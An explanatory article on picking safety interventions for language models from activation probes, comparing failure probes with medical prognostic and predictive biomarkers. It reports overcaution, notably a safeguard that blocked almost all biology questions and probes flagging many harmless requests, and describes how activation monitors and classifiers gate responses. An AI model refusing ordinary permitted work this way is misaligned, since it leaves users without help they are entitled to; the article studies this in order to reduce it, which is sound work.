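# Using internal activations to predict which safety intervention will work on a given input

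## What does choosing a safety intervention from activations involve?

Choosing a safety intervention from activations means using a language model's activations, the values it computes while turning a prompt into a reply, to decide which protective measure to apply to each request. Activations often contain information about a reply before the model has produced any of it, such as whether it is likely to be wrong or harmful. An intervention is any measure that makes the response to an input safer, such as a refusal, a cautionary line in the prompt, a check by a stronger model, or a direct change to the activations. Google DeepMind already uses activation-based monitors to catch misuse of its Gemini models. Such monitors determine whether to intervene. Choosing the right intervention for a particular input is harder, because it requires predicting what would fix the response as well as whether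 the response will go wrong.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current chatbots run on a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the path through the stack as a "residual stream". Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

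Every token has its own vector. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that the attention heads in each layer draw on the vectors of all earlier tokens. The vector at the last token of a prompt can therefore reflect the whole prompt, so researchers often examine it.

Because the layers communicate by addition, probes and steering can both use simple arithmetic. A probe can detect a property of the text by taking a weighted sum of the entries, and steering can change what the later layers compute by adding a vector.

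### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property from activations. To train one, researchers collect prompts with known labels (harmful or harmless, say), run the model on each, save the activations at a chosen layer and fit the classifier to them. The usual choice is a linear probe:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w holds one weight per entry, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores are close to the labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes x from a middle layer and, for its simplest probe, averages w · x over all the tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in a Llama model, chosen by comparing layers on held-out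 data.

Training a probe takes little data or computing time. *Undercurrent* (2026) trained a probe for toxic language on GPT-2 in about four minutes per run on a laptop. It used 2,000 online comments, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing when to stop and 15% for the final test. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a harmful-request probe needs 100 labelled examples per class.

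The GPT-2 probes reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *What is the Area under the Receiver Operating Curve (AUC) in Prediction?*, from Albert Einstein College of Medicine, includes a small table in which three patients with heart disease have predicted risks of 0.31, 0.46 and 0.55, and three without it have 0.01, 0.10 and 0.28. The sick patient has the higher score in all nine pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUROC is 1. If the 0.31 were 0.20, that patient would rank below the healthy patient at 0.28, and the AUROC would be 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores give 0.5. For a probe, prompts correspond to patients and failures to heart disease.

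Turning a ranking into a decision requires someone to pick a threshold above which the system acts, and a classifier with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the chosen threshold. *Harmful Intent* cites a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts once its threshold was strict enough to flag just 1% of harmless ones. A threshold that works on one dataset can also fail on another, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports. It also reports that on a fresh set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

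### Steering vectors

Steering changes the activations while the model is writing. The standard recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest. In an example from Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, one set concerns safe code and the other malicious code. The model runs on both, and the researcher averages the activations at one layer within each set and subtracts:

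v = (mean over safe prompts) − (mean over malicious prompts)

The result, v, is the steering vector. On a new prompt, the system replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common variants. An early method uses the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Its successor averages the difference over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates. Another method works on individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

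Steering requires tuning both the layer and the strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then tests nine strengths in each of nine layers around the best one. Steering too weakly has no effect, and steering too strongly ruins the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in a simplified model that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as strength increases, and that the strength at the peak varies by prompt. Using a single strength for all inputs is therefore a compromise, even when steering is the right intervention.

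### What a deployer can choose from

Steering is one of several possible interventions. The table lists the usual ones, the overhead each adds, and how each can damage a response that would have been fine without it.

| Intervention | What happens | Cost | How it can spoil a good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The model answers as usual | None | It cannot, but it leaves a bad response bad |
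| Added safety instruction | The system puts a cautionary line in the prompt | A few extra tokens | The model refuses or hedges on a harmless request |
| Steering | The system adds a vector to the activations | Little computation, but tuning beforehand | The push turns a right answer wrong or dulls unrelated abilities |
| Resampling | The model answers again, and the system picks one answer or takes the majority | A full generation per extra answer | A worse answer displaces a good one |
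| Retrieval | The system searches for documents and adds passages to the prompt | A search, a longer prompt, some delay | An irrelevant or false passage misleads the model |
| Refusal | The user gets no answer | Almost no computation | A legitimate user goes without help |
| Escalation | A stronger model or a person checks the exchange | A second model's run or a person's time | The checker blocks a harmless answer or holds it up |

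Two rates summarise how an intervention performs. The recovery rate is the share of otherwise failed responses that it corrects, and the disruption rate is the share of otherwise good responses that it spoils.

It is easy to underestimate how much an intervention disrupts behaviour that was already correct. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested steering on tasks where a model must track which item in a prompt goes with which. The system pushed the activations whenever a probe's reading disagreed with the model's output. Between 64% and 97% of the answers that were right beforehand stayed right, depending on the model. When the probe misread a correct case, the push moved the output away from the right answer. Steering can also harm performance on tasks unrelated to the target behaviour. Raj looked for steering settings that would lower scores on three general tests by no more than one percentage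 point, but only 37.5% of the selected settings both changed the target behaviour and stayed within that limit on fresh data.

Text in the prompt can backfire too. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that wording which invoked legal authority made small models refuse more harmless requests, though one might expect it to reduce refusals. That wording was not a safety instruction, but the result shows that the effect of an extra sentence is hard to predict. Retrieved text poses a different risk. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's safety checks also cover web results and files, so a retrieved passage can trigger a switch to a weaker model even when the user's own words were innocuous.

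Refusal and escalation both come in milder forms. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, instead of either fully complying or refusing. For escalation, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a guard that chooses at each step of an AI agent's work between going ahead, asking a human and refusing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute, rather than refusing them. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computation but the user never notices it, so a probe that uses little compute can still be useful there even if its precision is mediocre.

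### Why one policy for everyone is unattractive

Instead of choosing an intervention for each input, a deployer could treat every request alike. Never intervening lets every failure through, while applying maximum caution to every request causes over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The standard example, in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and harmful compliance together because a model can do well on one by doing badly on the other.

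Anthropic ran something close to a uniform policy in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. A writer for Understanding AI triggered this fallback by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company had expected the false alarms and accepted them because helping someone build a biological weapon could be catastrophic. That is a fair argument for a uniform policy when one kind of error is vastly worse than the other, but the difference is that large in few domains.

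Blanket measures also add substantially to computing costs. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23%. A probe adds very little, since the model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that running their probe costs about a millionth as much as running a language-model monitor.

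The loss of quality is harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of AI agents in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of the tasks its safeguards diverted to an older model. The two groups contained different tasks, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

### One request, start to finish

A user might ask for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. OpenAI gives this as an example of a question that could come from a hobbyist or from someone building explosives. As the model processes the prompt, the system copies the last token's activation vector from a middle layer.

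Next it computes a score. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, which multiplies the outputs of two probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. If the probes gave 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the fireworks question would score 0.63.

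The next step is to choose an intervention using a selection rule, a fixed procedure that maps scores to interventions. When the score is above 0.5, SafeSwitch switches on an extra component that steers the output toward an explained refusal. Otherwise it leaves the model alone. The fireworks question, which scored 0.63, would get the refusal, but that score gives no reason to prefer a refusal to a careful partial answer or a second opinion. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies prompts with corrupted text, proposes that a system could ask for a cleaner copy of a risky input, rerun it or use a more resource-intensive check, but the paper's risk score does not determine which of these to use.

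The model then generates its reply under the intervention that the rule picked, and a person or another model judges the result. A proper judgement counts both needless refusals and dangerous answers as failures, but it covers only the reply the user received. If the system refused a question about firework safety, for example, nobody can tell from ordinary logs whether the model would have given sound advice without the intervention, or therefore whether the refusal helped.

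### Three questions a score might answer

A score from activations could answer any of three questions: will the response fail, will this intervention fix it, and which intervention is best? They are easy to run together. Invented failure rates for three requests pull them apart:

| Request | No action | Steering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 15% |
| C | 5% | 12% | 6% |

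On request A, the model might have the right answer available but drift toward a popular misconception, while on B it might lack the fact, so that no change to its activations could supply it. A perfect forecast of failure correctly rules out intervening on C, where either measure would do more harm than good, but it gives A and B the same score. A score for whether steering will work separates A from B but doesn't determine what to do with B. Choosing the best option requires comparing all three columns and, in practice, the costs of the options.

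Retrieval is the best fixed intervention, meaning it does best on average when applied to every request, and its failure rate is about 25%. Steering only the requests likely to fail lowers the rate to 23%, and choosing the intervention to suit each request lowers it to 10%. Real gains could be much smaller, since they depend on how often different inputs need different interventions. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) finds that different failures tend to respond to different interventions.

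In medicine, a prognostic marker forecasts a patient's outcome, while a predictive marker forecasts how much a particular treatment will change it. Probes that predict failure differ in the same way from probes that predict whether steering will help, so the two need different training labels. A probe that predicts failure needs one judged response per prompt, but a probe that predicts whether steering will help needs results both with and without steering.

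## What is the difference between a prognostic and a predictive marker?

In medicine, a marker is something a doctor can measure before treatment, such as a mutation in a tumour, to help decide on the treatment. *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016), a guide from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, gives the standard definitions. A prognostic marker forecasts an event such as a relapse, while a predictive marker identifies people who are more likely than otherwise similar people to benefit from or be harmed by a particular treatment.

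A marker is therefore predictive only for a given treatment compared with a given alternative. Outside cancer medicine, doctors often use other names for predictive markers. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* (McShane, 2012) lists "treatment effect modifier" and "treatment-selection marker", which are both harder to misread.

Doctors have confused the two kinds of marker in practice. Some used sex and tumour type to decide which lung cancer patients should receive drugs such as erlotinib, because they believed these traits showed who would benefit. Clark's *Prognostic factors versus predictive factors* (2008) examined a trial of erlotinib and found that both traits helped forecast how patients would fare but not who would benefit from the drug, which makes them prognostic rather than predictive.

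### KRAS and cetuximab

KRAS mutation status is a nearly pure example of a predictive marker for the colorectal cancer drug cetuximab. Cetuximab blocks EGFR, a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell, where the KRAS protein relays them further. Certain KRAS mutations keep this protein active even when EGFR is blocked, so the drug should have no effect on tumors with those mutations.

A trial called CO.17 randomly assigned 572 patients, all of whom had run out of standard options, to cetuximab plus supportive care or to supportive care alone. Median survival was 6.1 months with the drug and 4.6 without it, according to *Evaluating the Time Toxicity of Cancer Treatment in the CCTG CO.17 Trial*. Karapetis, Khambata-Ford and colleagues (2008), in *K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer*, then tested stored tumour samples from 394 of the patients and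 split the results by KRAS status:

| Tumour | Median survival with cetuximab | Median survival with supportive care alone | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal KRAS (230 patients) | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 0.55 |
| Mutated KRAS (164 patients) | 4.5 months | 4.6 months | 0.98 |

The hazard ratio is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. Cetuximab had a hazard ratio of 0.55 in patients with normal KRAS, a 45% lower death rate, and almost no effect in patients with mutated KRAS. The average survival gain of six weeks across all patients therefore understated the benefit for the first group and overstated it for the second.

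The supportive-care column shows that KRAS had almost no prognostic value here. Without the drug, patients with and without the mutation lived about equally long (hazard ratio 1.01). The test would have been very useful to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe cetuximab, but not for estimating how long a patient would live without it.

Later evidence from the CRYSTAL trial, which added cetuximab to chemotherapy, supports this. *Molecular and genetic targets within metastatic colorectal cancer* reports that the hazard ratio for death was 0.69 in patients without mutations in the RAS genes (KRAS and its close relatives) and 1.05 in patients with them. Even a good predictive marker only improves the odds that a treatment will work. In CO.17, tumours responded to the drug in just 12.8% of the patients with normal KRAS, and some of the others got worse quickly.

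### Why the untreated group matters

If the Karapetis study had included only patients who took cetuximab, it would have found median survival of 9.5 months without the KRAS mutation and 4.5 months with it, but it could not have shown whether the mutation blocked the drug or just came with a more aggressive cancer. The second explanation was plausible because the largest earlier study had linked KRAS mutations to a 26% higher risk of death. Comparison with the supportive-care group ruled it out for these patients.

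Data from treated patients alone can also hide a predictive marker. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group describes a marker whose carriers do badly on standard therapy, while a new drug brings them up to the level of everyone else. Among patients on the new drug, carriers and non-carriers do equally well, so the marker looks useless even though only carriers benefit from the drug.

The same problem arises when a deployer steers every response a language model gives and logs a probe score for each. Suppose 50% of the high-scoring responses fail, and 20% of the low-scoring ones. If the failure rates without steering are also 50% and 20%, steering does nothing and the score is purely prognostic. If they are 80% and 20%, steering prevents three failures in every ten high-scoring responses and none among the low-scoring ones. The deployer's logs would be the same in both cases because they include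 no unsteered responses.

Medical researchers sometimes skip the comparison. The definitive trials of the melanoma drug vemurafenib enrolled only patients with a particular BRAF mutation, because there was already strong early evidence that the drug would not work without it. To skip the comparison for steering, a developer would need a similarly firm understanding of why steering works on some inputs and not on others.

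### The distinction in formulas

Let p(m, t) be the probability that a response fails when the marker has the value m and the deployer applies t, where t = 0 means no intervention and t = 1 means the intervention. Then:

- a marker is prognostic if p(m, 0) changes with m;
- a marker is predictive if p(m, 0) − p(m, 1) changes with m.

The difference p(m, 0) − p(m, 1) is the intervention's benefit in percentage points, and it is negative where the intervention does harm. To choose between two interventions a and b, the deployer needs p(m, a) − p(m, b) instead.

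Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers*, write the same idea as a model of the outcome:

outcome = h(X) + z(X) · T

X stands for the patient's characteristics, and T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The function h gives the outcome without treatment, and z gives the change caused by treatment. A characteristic that affects only h is purely prognostic, and one that affects only z is purely predictive. Sechidis and colleagues expect almost every real marker to be both prognostic and predictive to some degree, usually with one dominating.

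A standard failure probe is trained on responses the model gave without an intervention, so T, and therefore the z term, is 0 in every training example. More data of this kind will keep improving the estimate of h but will provide no information about z.

### Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale

When an intervention's effect differs between marker values, statisticians speak of a treatment-by-marker interaction. That sounds like a plain fact about the world, but it partly depends on how one measures the effect. Take an invented intervention that halves the failure rate wherever a deployer uses it:

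| | High marker value | Low marker value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without the intervention | 60% | 10% |
| Failure rate with it | 30% | 5% |
| Absolute reduction | 30 points | 5 points |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio | 0.29 | 0.47 |

The ratio of failure rates shows no interaction, because the intervention halves the failure rate in both groups. The absolute reduction shows a large interaction, because the failure rate falls six times as much at high marker values. Logistic regression estimates the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) and also shows an interaction.

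A marker can also show an interaction on the odds-ratio scale but none on the absolute scale. In *Classification of Companion Diagnostics*, Huber, Friede and colleagues (2021) construct a case in which a drug raises the chance of a good response from 50% to 65% in one group and from 75% to 90% in another. The absolute gain is 15 points in both groups, but the odds ratios are 1.86 and 3.00. They point out that if a treatment has an effect, the absence of an interaction on one scale usually means there is one on the other.

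This difference affects treatment decisions. In *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, Cuzick (2018) concludes that for treatments without a specific biological target, a patient's prognosis is often more important than an interaction, because the same relative benefit prevents more recurrences in patients whose prognosis is poor. One example is chemotherapy for breast cancer, where a key prognostic marker is whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Among women aged 50 to 69, the relative benefit of chemotherapy was, if anything, slightly smaller when the cancer had reached the nodes (a hazard ratio for recurrence of 0.83, against 0.77). But the absolute benefit was twice as large, at 1.6% a year against 0.8%, because those women had more recurrences to prevent. Cuzick's institute has received money from companies that sell prognostic tests, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

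The absolute scale is also the right one for a deployer, since users experience individual failures, not ratios. But by the formula p(m, 0) − p(m, 1), the marker in the halving example counts as predictive even though it carries no information about the intervention. The benefit at each marker value is simply half the untreated failure rate. It is therefore worth asking whether a candidate marker improves the forecast of benefit once the risk of failure is already known. A forecast of risk can sometimes be enough to decide whether to use a single intervention, but if a second intervention removed only 40% of failures at every marker value, the halving one would be better everywhere and the marker would have no bearing on the choice between them.

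### A marker can be useless for forecasting and ideal for choosing

Now take a marker with the opposite profile. Without an intervention, 40% of responses fail at high and low values alike. An added instruction helps only at high values, and steering helps only at low ones:

| Failure rate | High marker value | Low marker value |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 40% | 40% |
| Added instruction | 10% | 40% |
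| Steering | 40% | 10% |

This marker predicts failure no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), but it is very useful for choosing between the two interventions. If half of all requests have high values, adding the instruction to every request gives a failure rate of 25%, and so does steering every request. Using the marker to choose the intervention for each request lowers the failure rate to 10%.

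Even a perfect forecast of failure would not close that gap. If the deployer added the instruction only to requests that would otherwise fail, the overall rate would still be 25%, assuming the instruction causes no new failures.

A research team that screens hundreds of candidate probes will naturally rank them by how well they forecast failure and keep the top few, and so would discard this marker. Oncologists would likewise have discarded KRAS if they had selected markers by how well they forecast survival under supportive care.

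### Quantitative and qualitative interaction

An interaction is quantitative when the treatment helps at every marker value but helps more at some than at others, and qualitative when the best option depends on the marker value. In *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers*, Jóźwiak, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call an interaction qualitative if the new treatment is better at one marker level and equal or worse at the other. They say only this kind can guide a choice of treatment.

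The lung cancer drug gefitinib shows how much a qualitative interaction can matter. Huber and colleagues describe the IPASS trial, which compared it with chemotherapy. Across all patients, the hazard ratio for the cancer progressing or the patient dying was 0.74, which favoured gefitinib. The ratio was 0.48 in patients whose tumours had EGFR mutations and 2.85 in patients without them. Gefitinib was therefore better on average but much worse for an identifiable group of patients. European regulators approved it only for patients with the mutations. The evidence is limited because the researchers split the patients after the fact, most patients had no usable mutation result, and overall survival differed far less between the groups.

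A reversal of this kind also has the advantage of not depending on the scale used to measure the effect. If steering lowers the failure rate at one marker value and raises it at another, then differences, ratios and odds ratios all show a benefit at the first value and harm at the second. If steering helps at both values but by different amounts, the apparent interaction might vanish under a different measure.

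Jóźwiak and colleagues' rule is a little too strict when interventions have side effects, and the FDA-NIH guide makes an exception for toxicity and other drawbacks. In the halving example, the intervention reduces failures at both marker values, so the interaction is quantitative at most. But if each use also annoys or delays users, and the deployer considers this as bad as a 10-point rise in the failure rate, the net benefit is 20 points at high values and minus 5 at low ones, so the best option at low values is to do nothing. Likewise, "no benefit" from cetuximab in patients with mutated KRAS means a net loss, because the drug brought more rashes, infections, confusion and pain.

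Any intervention on a language model can make good responses worse, so a deployer has to include that harm in the outcome before deciding which kind of interaction is present.

### From patients to prompts

The medical terms carry over to language models fairly directly:

| Term | In the cetuximab trial | On a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person with advanced colorectal cancer | One input to a particular model |
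| Treatment | Cetuximab | Steering, an added instruction, retrieval and so on |
| Control group | Patients on supportive care alone | Comparable inputs with no intervention |
| Outcome | Survival | A judged response, with needless refusals counted as failures |
| Prognostic marker | A trait that forecasts survival without cetuximab | A score that forecasts whether the untouched response will fail |
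| Predictive marker | KRAS status | A score that forecasts how much steering, say, will lower the chance of failure |
| Response marker | Tumour scans every eight weeks during treatment | Activations read after steering has begun |
| Qualitative interaction | Cetuximab is worth giving only with normal KRAS | Steering is best at some scores and retrieval at others |

A response marker comes too late to pick the first intervention, though it could tell a system to stop or to switch.

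"No intervention" means nothing added to the chatbot's existing setup, which includes its safety training and usually a system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer). McShane notes that doctors sometimes extend prognosis in a similar way, to cover patients on a standard therapy that everyone receives. The untreated failure rate, p(m, 0), is therefore the rate under that setup. If the deployer rewrites the system prompt, p(m, 0) changes, and a probe that forecast failures well before the change may not do so afterwards.

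In machine learning, "predictive" describes any measurement that helps to forecast anything, so researchers routinely call a failure probe predictive when a doctor would call it prognostic. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through a task in many rounds, has a section headed "Internal States Predict Failure Before Behavior Does". For one model on an online shopping task, the probe's AUROC for eventual failure rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. This makes the probe a good prognostic marker, and the system uses it to abandon runs that are likely to fail. That use is reasonable, because whether stopping a run is worthwhile depends on whether it would otherwise fail. But the AUROC doesn't measure whether a hint or a fresh start would have rescued the run.

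*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes closer to the medical distinction, but it uses "predictive" in the opposite way. It contrasts "predictive information", which a probe can read from the activations, with "causal steerability", which is how well pushing the activations along a direction changes the model's behaviour. It explains why the best direction for one need not be the best for the other. In medicine, a predictive marker concerns the effect of a treatment, so it is closer to causal steerability than to what the paper calls predictive information.

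Confusing the two kinds of marker can cause harm when people act on the mistake. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of forecasting models for hospitals, lists "semantic overreach" among their recurring failures, meaning that people read a forecast based on associations as the effect of a treatment. Sechidis and colleagues point out that doctors who mistake a prognostic marker for a predictive one may restrict a drug to some patients when all of them should have it. Doctors who make the opposite mistake miss a real difference between patients and treat everyone alike. A deployer could make the first mistake by steering only the inputs that a failure probe flags, and the second by dropping a probe because it forecasts failure poorly.

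### "Model Medicine" and its claim to predict treatment outcomes

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) extends the medical comparison into a proposed discipline of fifteen branches for diagnosing and treating AI models. It includes a scanning tool, Neural MRI, that combines existing methods for examining a model's internals. Jeong writes that the tool can "predict intervention outcomes", which is what a predictive marker does.

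The claim rests on six small models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The treatment here is instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Jeong gave every model the same prompt, "The capital of France is", then disabled or distorted internal components one at a time and counted how often the model's top choice for the next word changed. Tuning made Gemma less robust, since none of 30 disturbances changed the base model's answer but 8 of 24 changed the tuned model's. For Llama the count fell from 4 of 24 to 2, and for Qwen it stayed at 3.

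Jeong proposes that tuning has to build a fragile new circuit when the base model has none for the task, strengthens a weak circuit, and leaves a strong one mostly unchanged. If that is right, the state of the circuit before tuning would be a predictive marker with a qualitative interaction, since the same treatment harms one model and helps another. But each of the three patterns comes from only one model family, and Jeong worked out the rule from the same models it explains. Nobody predicted the result for a new model and then tuned it to check. The marker also distinguishes models rather than inputs, so even if it were confirmed, it could not help a deployer choose an intervention for a particular request.

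Jeong's other main result is prognostic. Llama and Qwen each have a component in their first layer whose removal wrecks the output. Removing Llama's lowers the model's raw score for its answer by 17.6 before tuning and 17.4 after, and the figures for Qwen are 18.3 and 18.1. Because the weakness is about equally severe before and after tuning, it is a property of the model and not an effect of the treatment, although Jeong presents it as a way to predict where fine-tuning will fail. Jeong acknowledges that the work is early and calls the part of the framework that deals with treatment "entirely theoretical".

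## How does medicine test whether a marker predicts benefit from a treatment?

To find out whether a marker predicts benefit, medical researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or a control, then check whether the treatment's effect differs between patients with different marker values. Statisticians call this check an interaction test. The arithmetic is simple, but the test requires a large number of patients, and researchers often use less demanding substitutes that can give the wrong answer.

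### The interaction test

Take an invented trial of 400 patients, with 100 in each combination of marker value and treatment:

| | Failure rate, control | Failure rate, treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High marker value | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Low marker value | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

One regression equation can describe all four failure rates:

failure rate = β₀ + β₁T + β₂M + β₃(T × M)

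T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, and M is 1 for patients with a high marker value and 0 for the others. The coefficients are then:

- β₀ = 0.40, the failure rate of untreated low-marker patients;
- β₁ = −0.10, the effect of treatment on low-marker patients;
- β₂ = 0.20, the extra failures among high-marker patients without treatment, which is the marker's prognostic value;
- β₃ = −0.10, the extra effect of treatment on high-marker patients.

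The product T × M equals 1 only for treated patients with a high marker value, so its coefficient, β₃, is the interaction. If β₃ differs from zero, the marker is predictive on the absolute scale. β₁ is the treatment's effect in patients with a low marker value, which is 10 points here, while the average effect across all patients is 15.

To judge whether β₃ could be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error, the typical size of its random error. For outcomes that either happen or don't, Han, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Use of Marker Strategy Design to Detect Predictive Marker Effect*, calculate the standard error from the failure rate p and the number of patients n in each of the four cells:

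standard error = √(sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four cells)

By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. McShane explains that for survival times, the interaction is usually one hazard ratio divided by the other. For KRAS and cetuximab, the interaction is 0.55 divided by 0.98, or 0.56.

### Why treated patients alone cannot answer the question

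If everyone in a study takes the drug, T is always 1 and the equation shrinks to:

failure rate = (β₀ + β₁) + (β₂ + β₃)M

A researcher can now estimate only the sum of β₂ and β₃, and so cannot separate prognosis from prediction. In the invented trial the sum is 0.10, because 40% of treated high-marker patients fail, compared with 30% of treated low-marker patients. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that the treatment works better for low-marker patients, even though it reduced the failure rate by twice as much in the high-marker group.

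Regulators have sometimes accepted evidence of this kind. Dobbin, Cesano and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer*, describe the approval of a test for PD-L1, a protein on tumour cells, to select lung cancer patients for the drug pembrolizumab. The supporting trial, which had no control group, found that lasting responses were associated with PD-L1 on at least half of the tumour cells. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* objects to such inferences because patients with a good prognosis also respond better to chemotherapy. The objection is right for choosing between drugs, but the trial did help to identify patients with a reasonable chance of responding.

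A control group doesn't solve the problem if doctors decide who joins it. Suppose they give the new drug to the fitter high-marker patients but choose among low-marker patients at random. The fitter patients' better outcomes would then bias β₃. Randomisation prevents this. Medicine depends on it because a patient can follow only one course of treatment at a time, whereas a developer can replay the same prompt under several interventions.

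### "It works in one group only"

The most common shortcut is to test the treatment separately in each marker group. In the invented trial, the reduction is 20 points in high-marker patients (standard error 6.9 points, p ≈ 0.004) and 10 points in low-marker patients (standard error 6.7 points, p ≈ 0.14). These results don't establish that the treatment works only in high-marker patients, even though only their reduction is statistically significant.

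The trial does not support that. The difference between the two reductions is 10 points with a standard error of 9.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.30. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 29 points, so the benefit could be the same in both groups, somewhat larger in the low-marker group or much larger in the high-marker group. The trial does show an average reduction of 15 points, with a p-value of about 0.002. If doctors withheld the treatment from low-marker patients, the best estimate is that ten more in every hundred of them would fail.

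Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies appear to find interactions. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) measured how often it misleads by simulating trials in which the treatment had the same effect in two subgroups. The interaction test wrongly found a difference in 5% of the simulations, the rate expected at that significance level. Testing each subgroup separately suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of them, depending mostly on whether the treatment worked at all. A treatment that works will often miss significance in one subgroup by chance, since each contains only half the patients.

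Researchers have been slow to adopt the proper test, which is an interaction test. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* cites four reviews of trials from between 1985 and 2006, in which the share of trials reporting one ranged from 6% to 43%.

The opposite mistake is to treat a p-value of 0.30 as proof that the marker is useless. This trial cannot rule out an interaction of 29 points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

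### How many patients the test needs

Suppose N patients are split evenly among the four cells, and σ is the standard deviation of their outcomes. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 patients, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four averages, each over N/4 patients, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. In the invented trial, the standard errors are 4.8 points for the overall effect and 9.6 for the interaction.

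Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients. A trial therefore needs four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the overall effect. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which makes it sixteen times. In general, if r is the size of the interaction divided by the overall effect, the multiple is (2/r)². The first three rows below use examples from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023):

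| Reduction, low marker | Reduction, high marker | Overall effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 points | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 18 points | 22 points | 20 | 4 | 100 times |

The figure of sixteen depends on a guess about the size of the interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* defends the guess by arguing that a treatment's effect usually varies only moderately between groups. McShane's estimate is two to four times the sample, which by the same formula corresponds to an interaction at least as large as the overall effect. When nearly all the benefit goes to one group, as with KRAS, an ordinary trial may be large enough.

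For the invented trial, 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take about 320 patients for the 15-point overall effect and about 2,900 for the 10-point interaction. If only one patient in ten has a high marker value, instead of half, the interaction requires almost three times as many patients. Errors in measuring the marker increase the number further.

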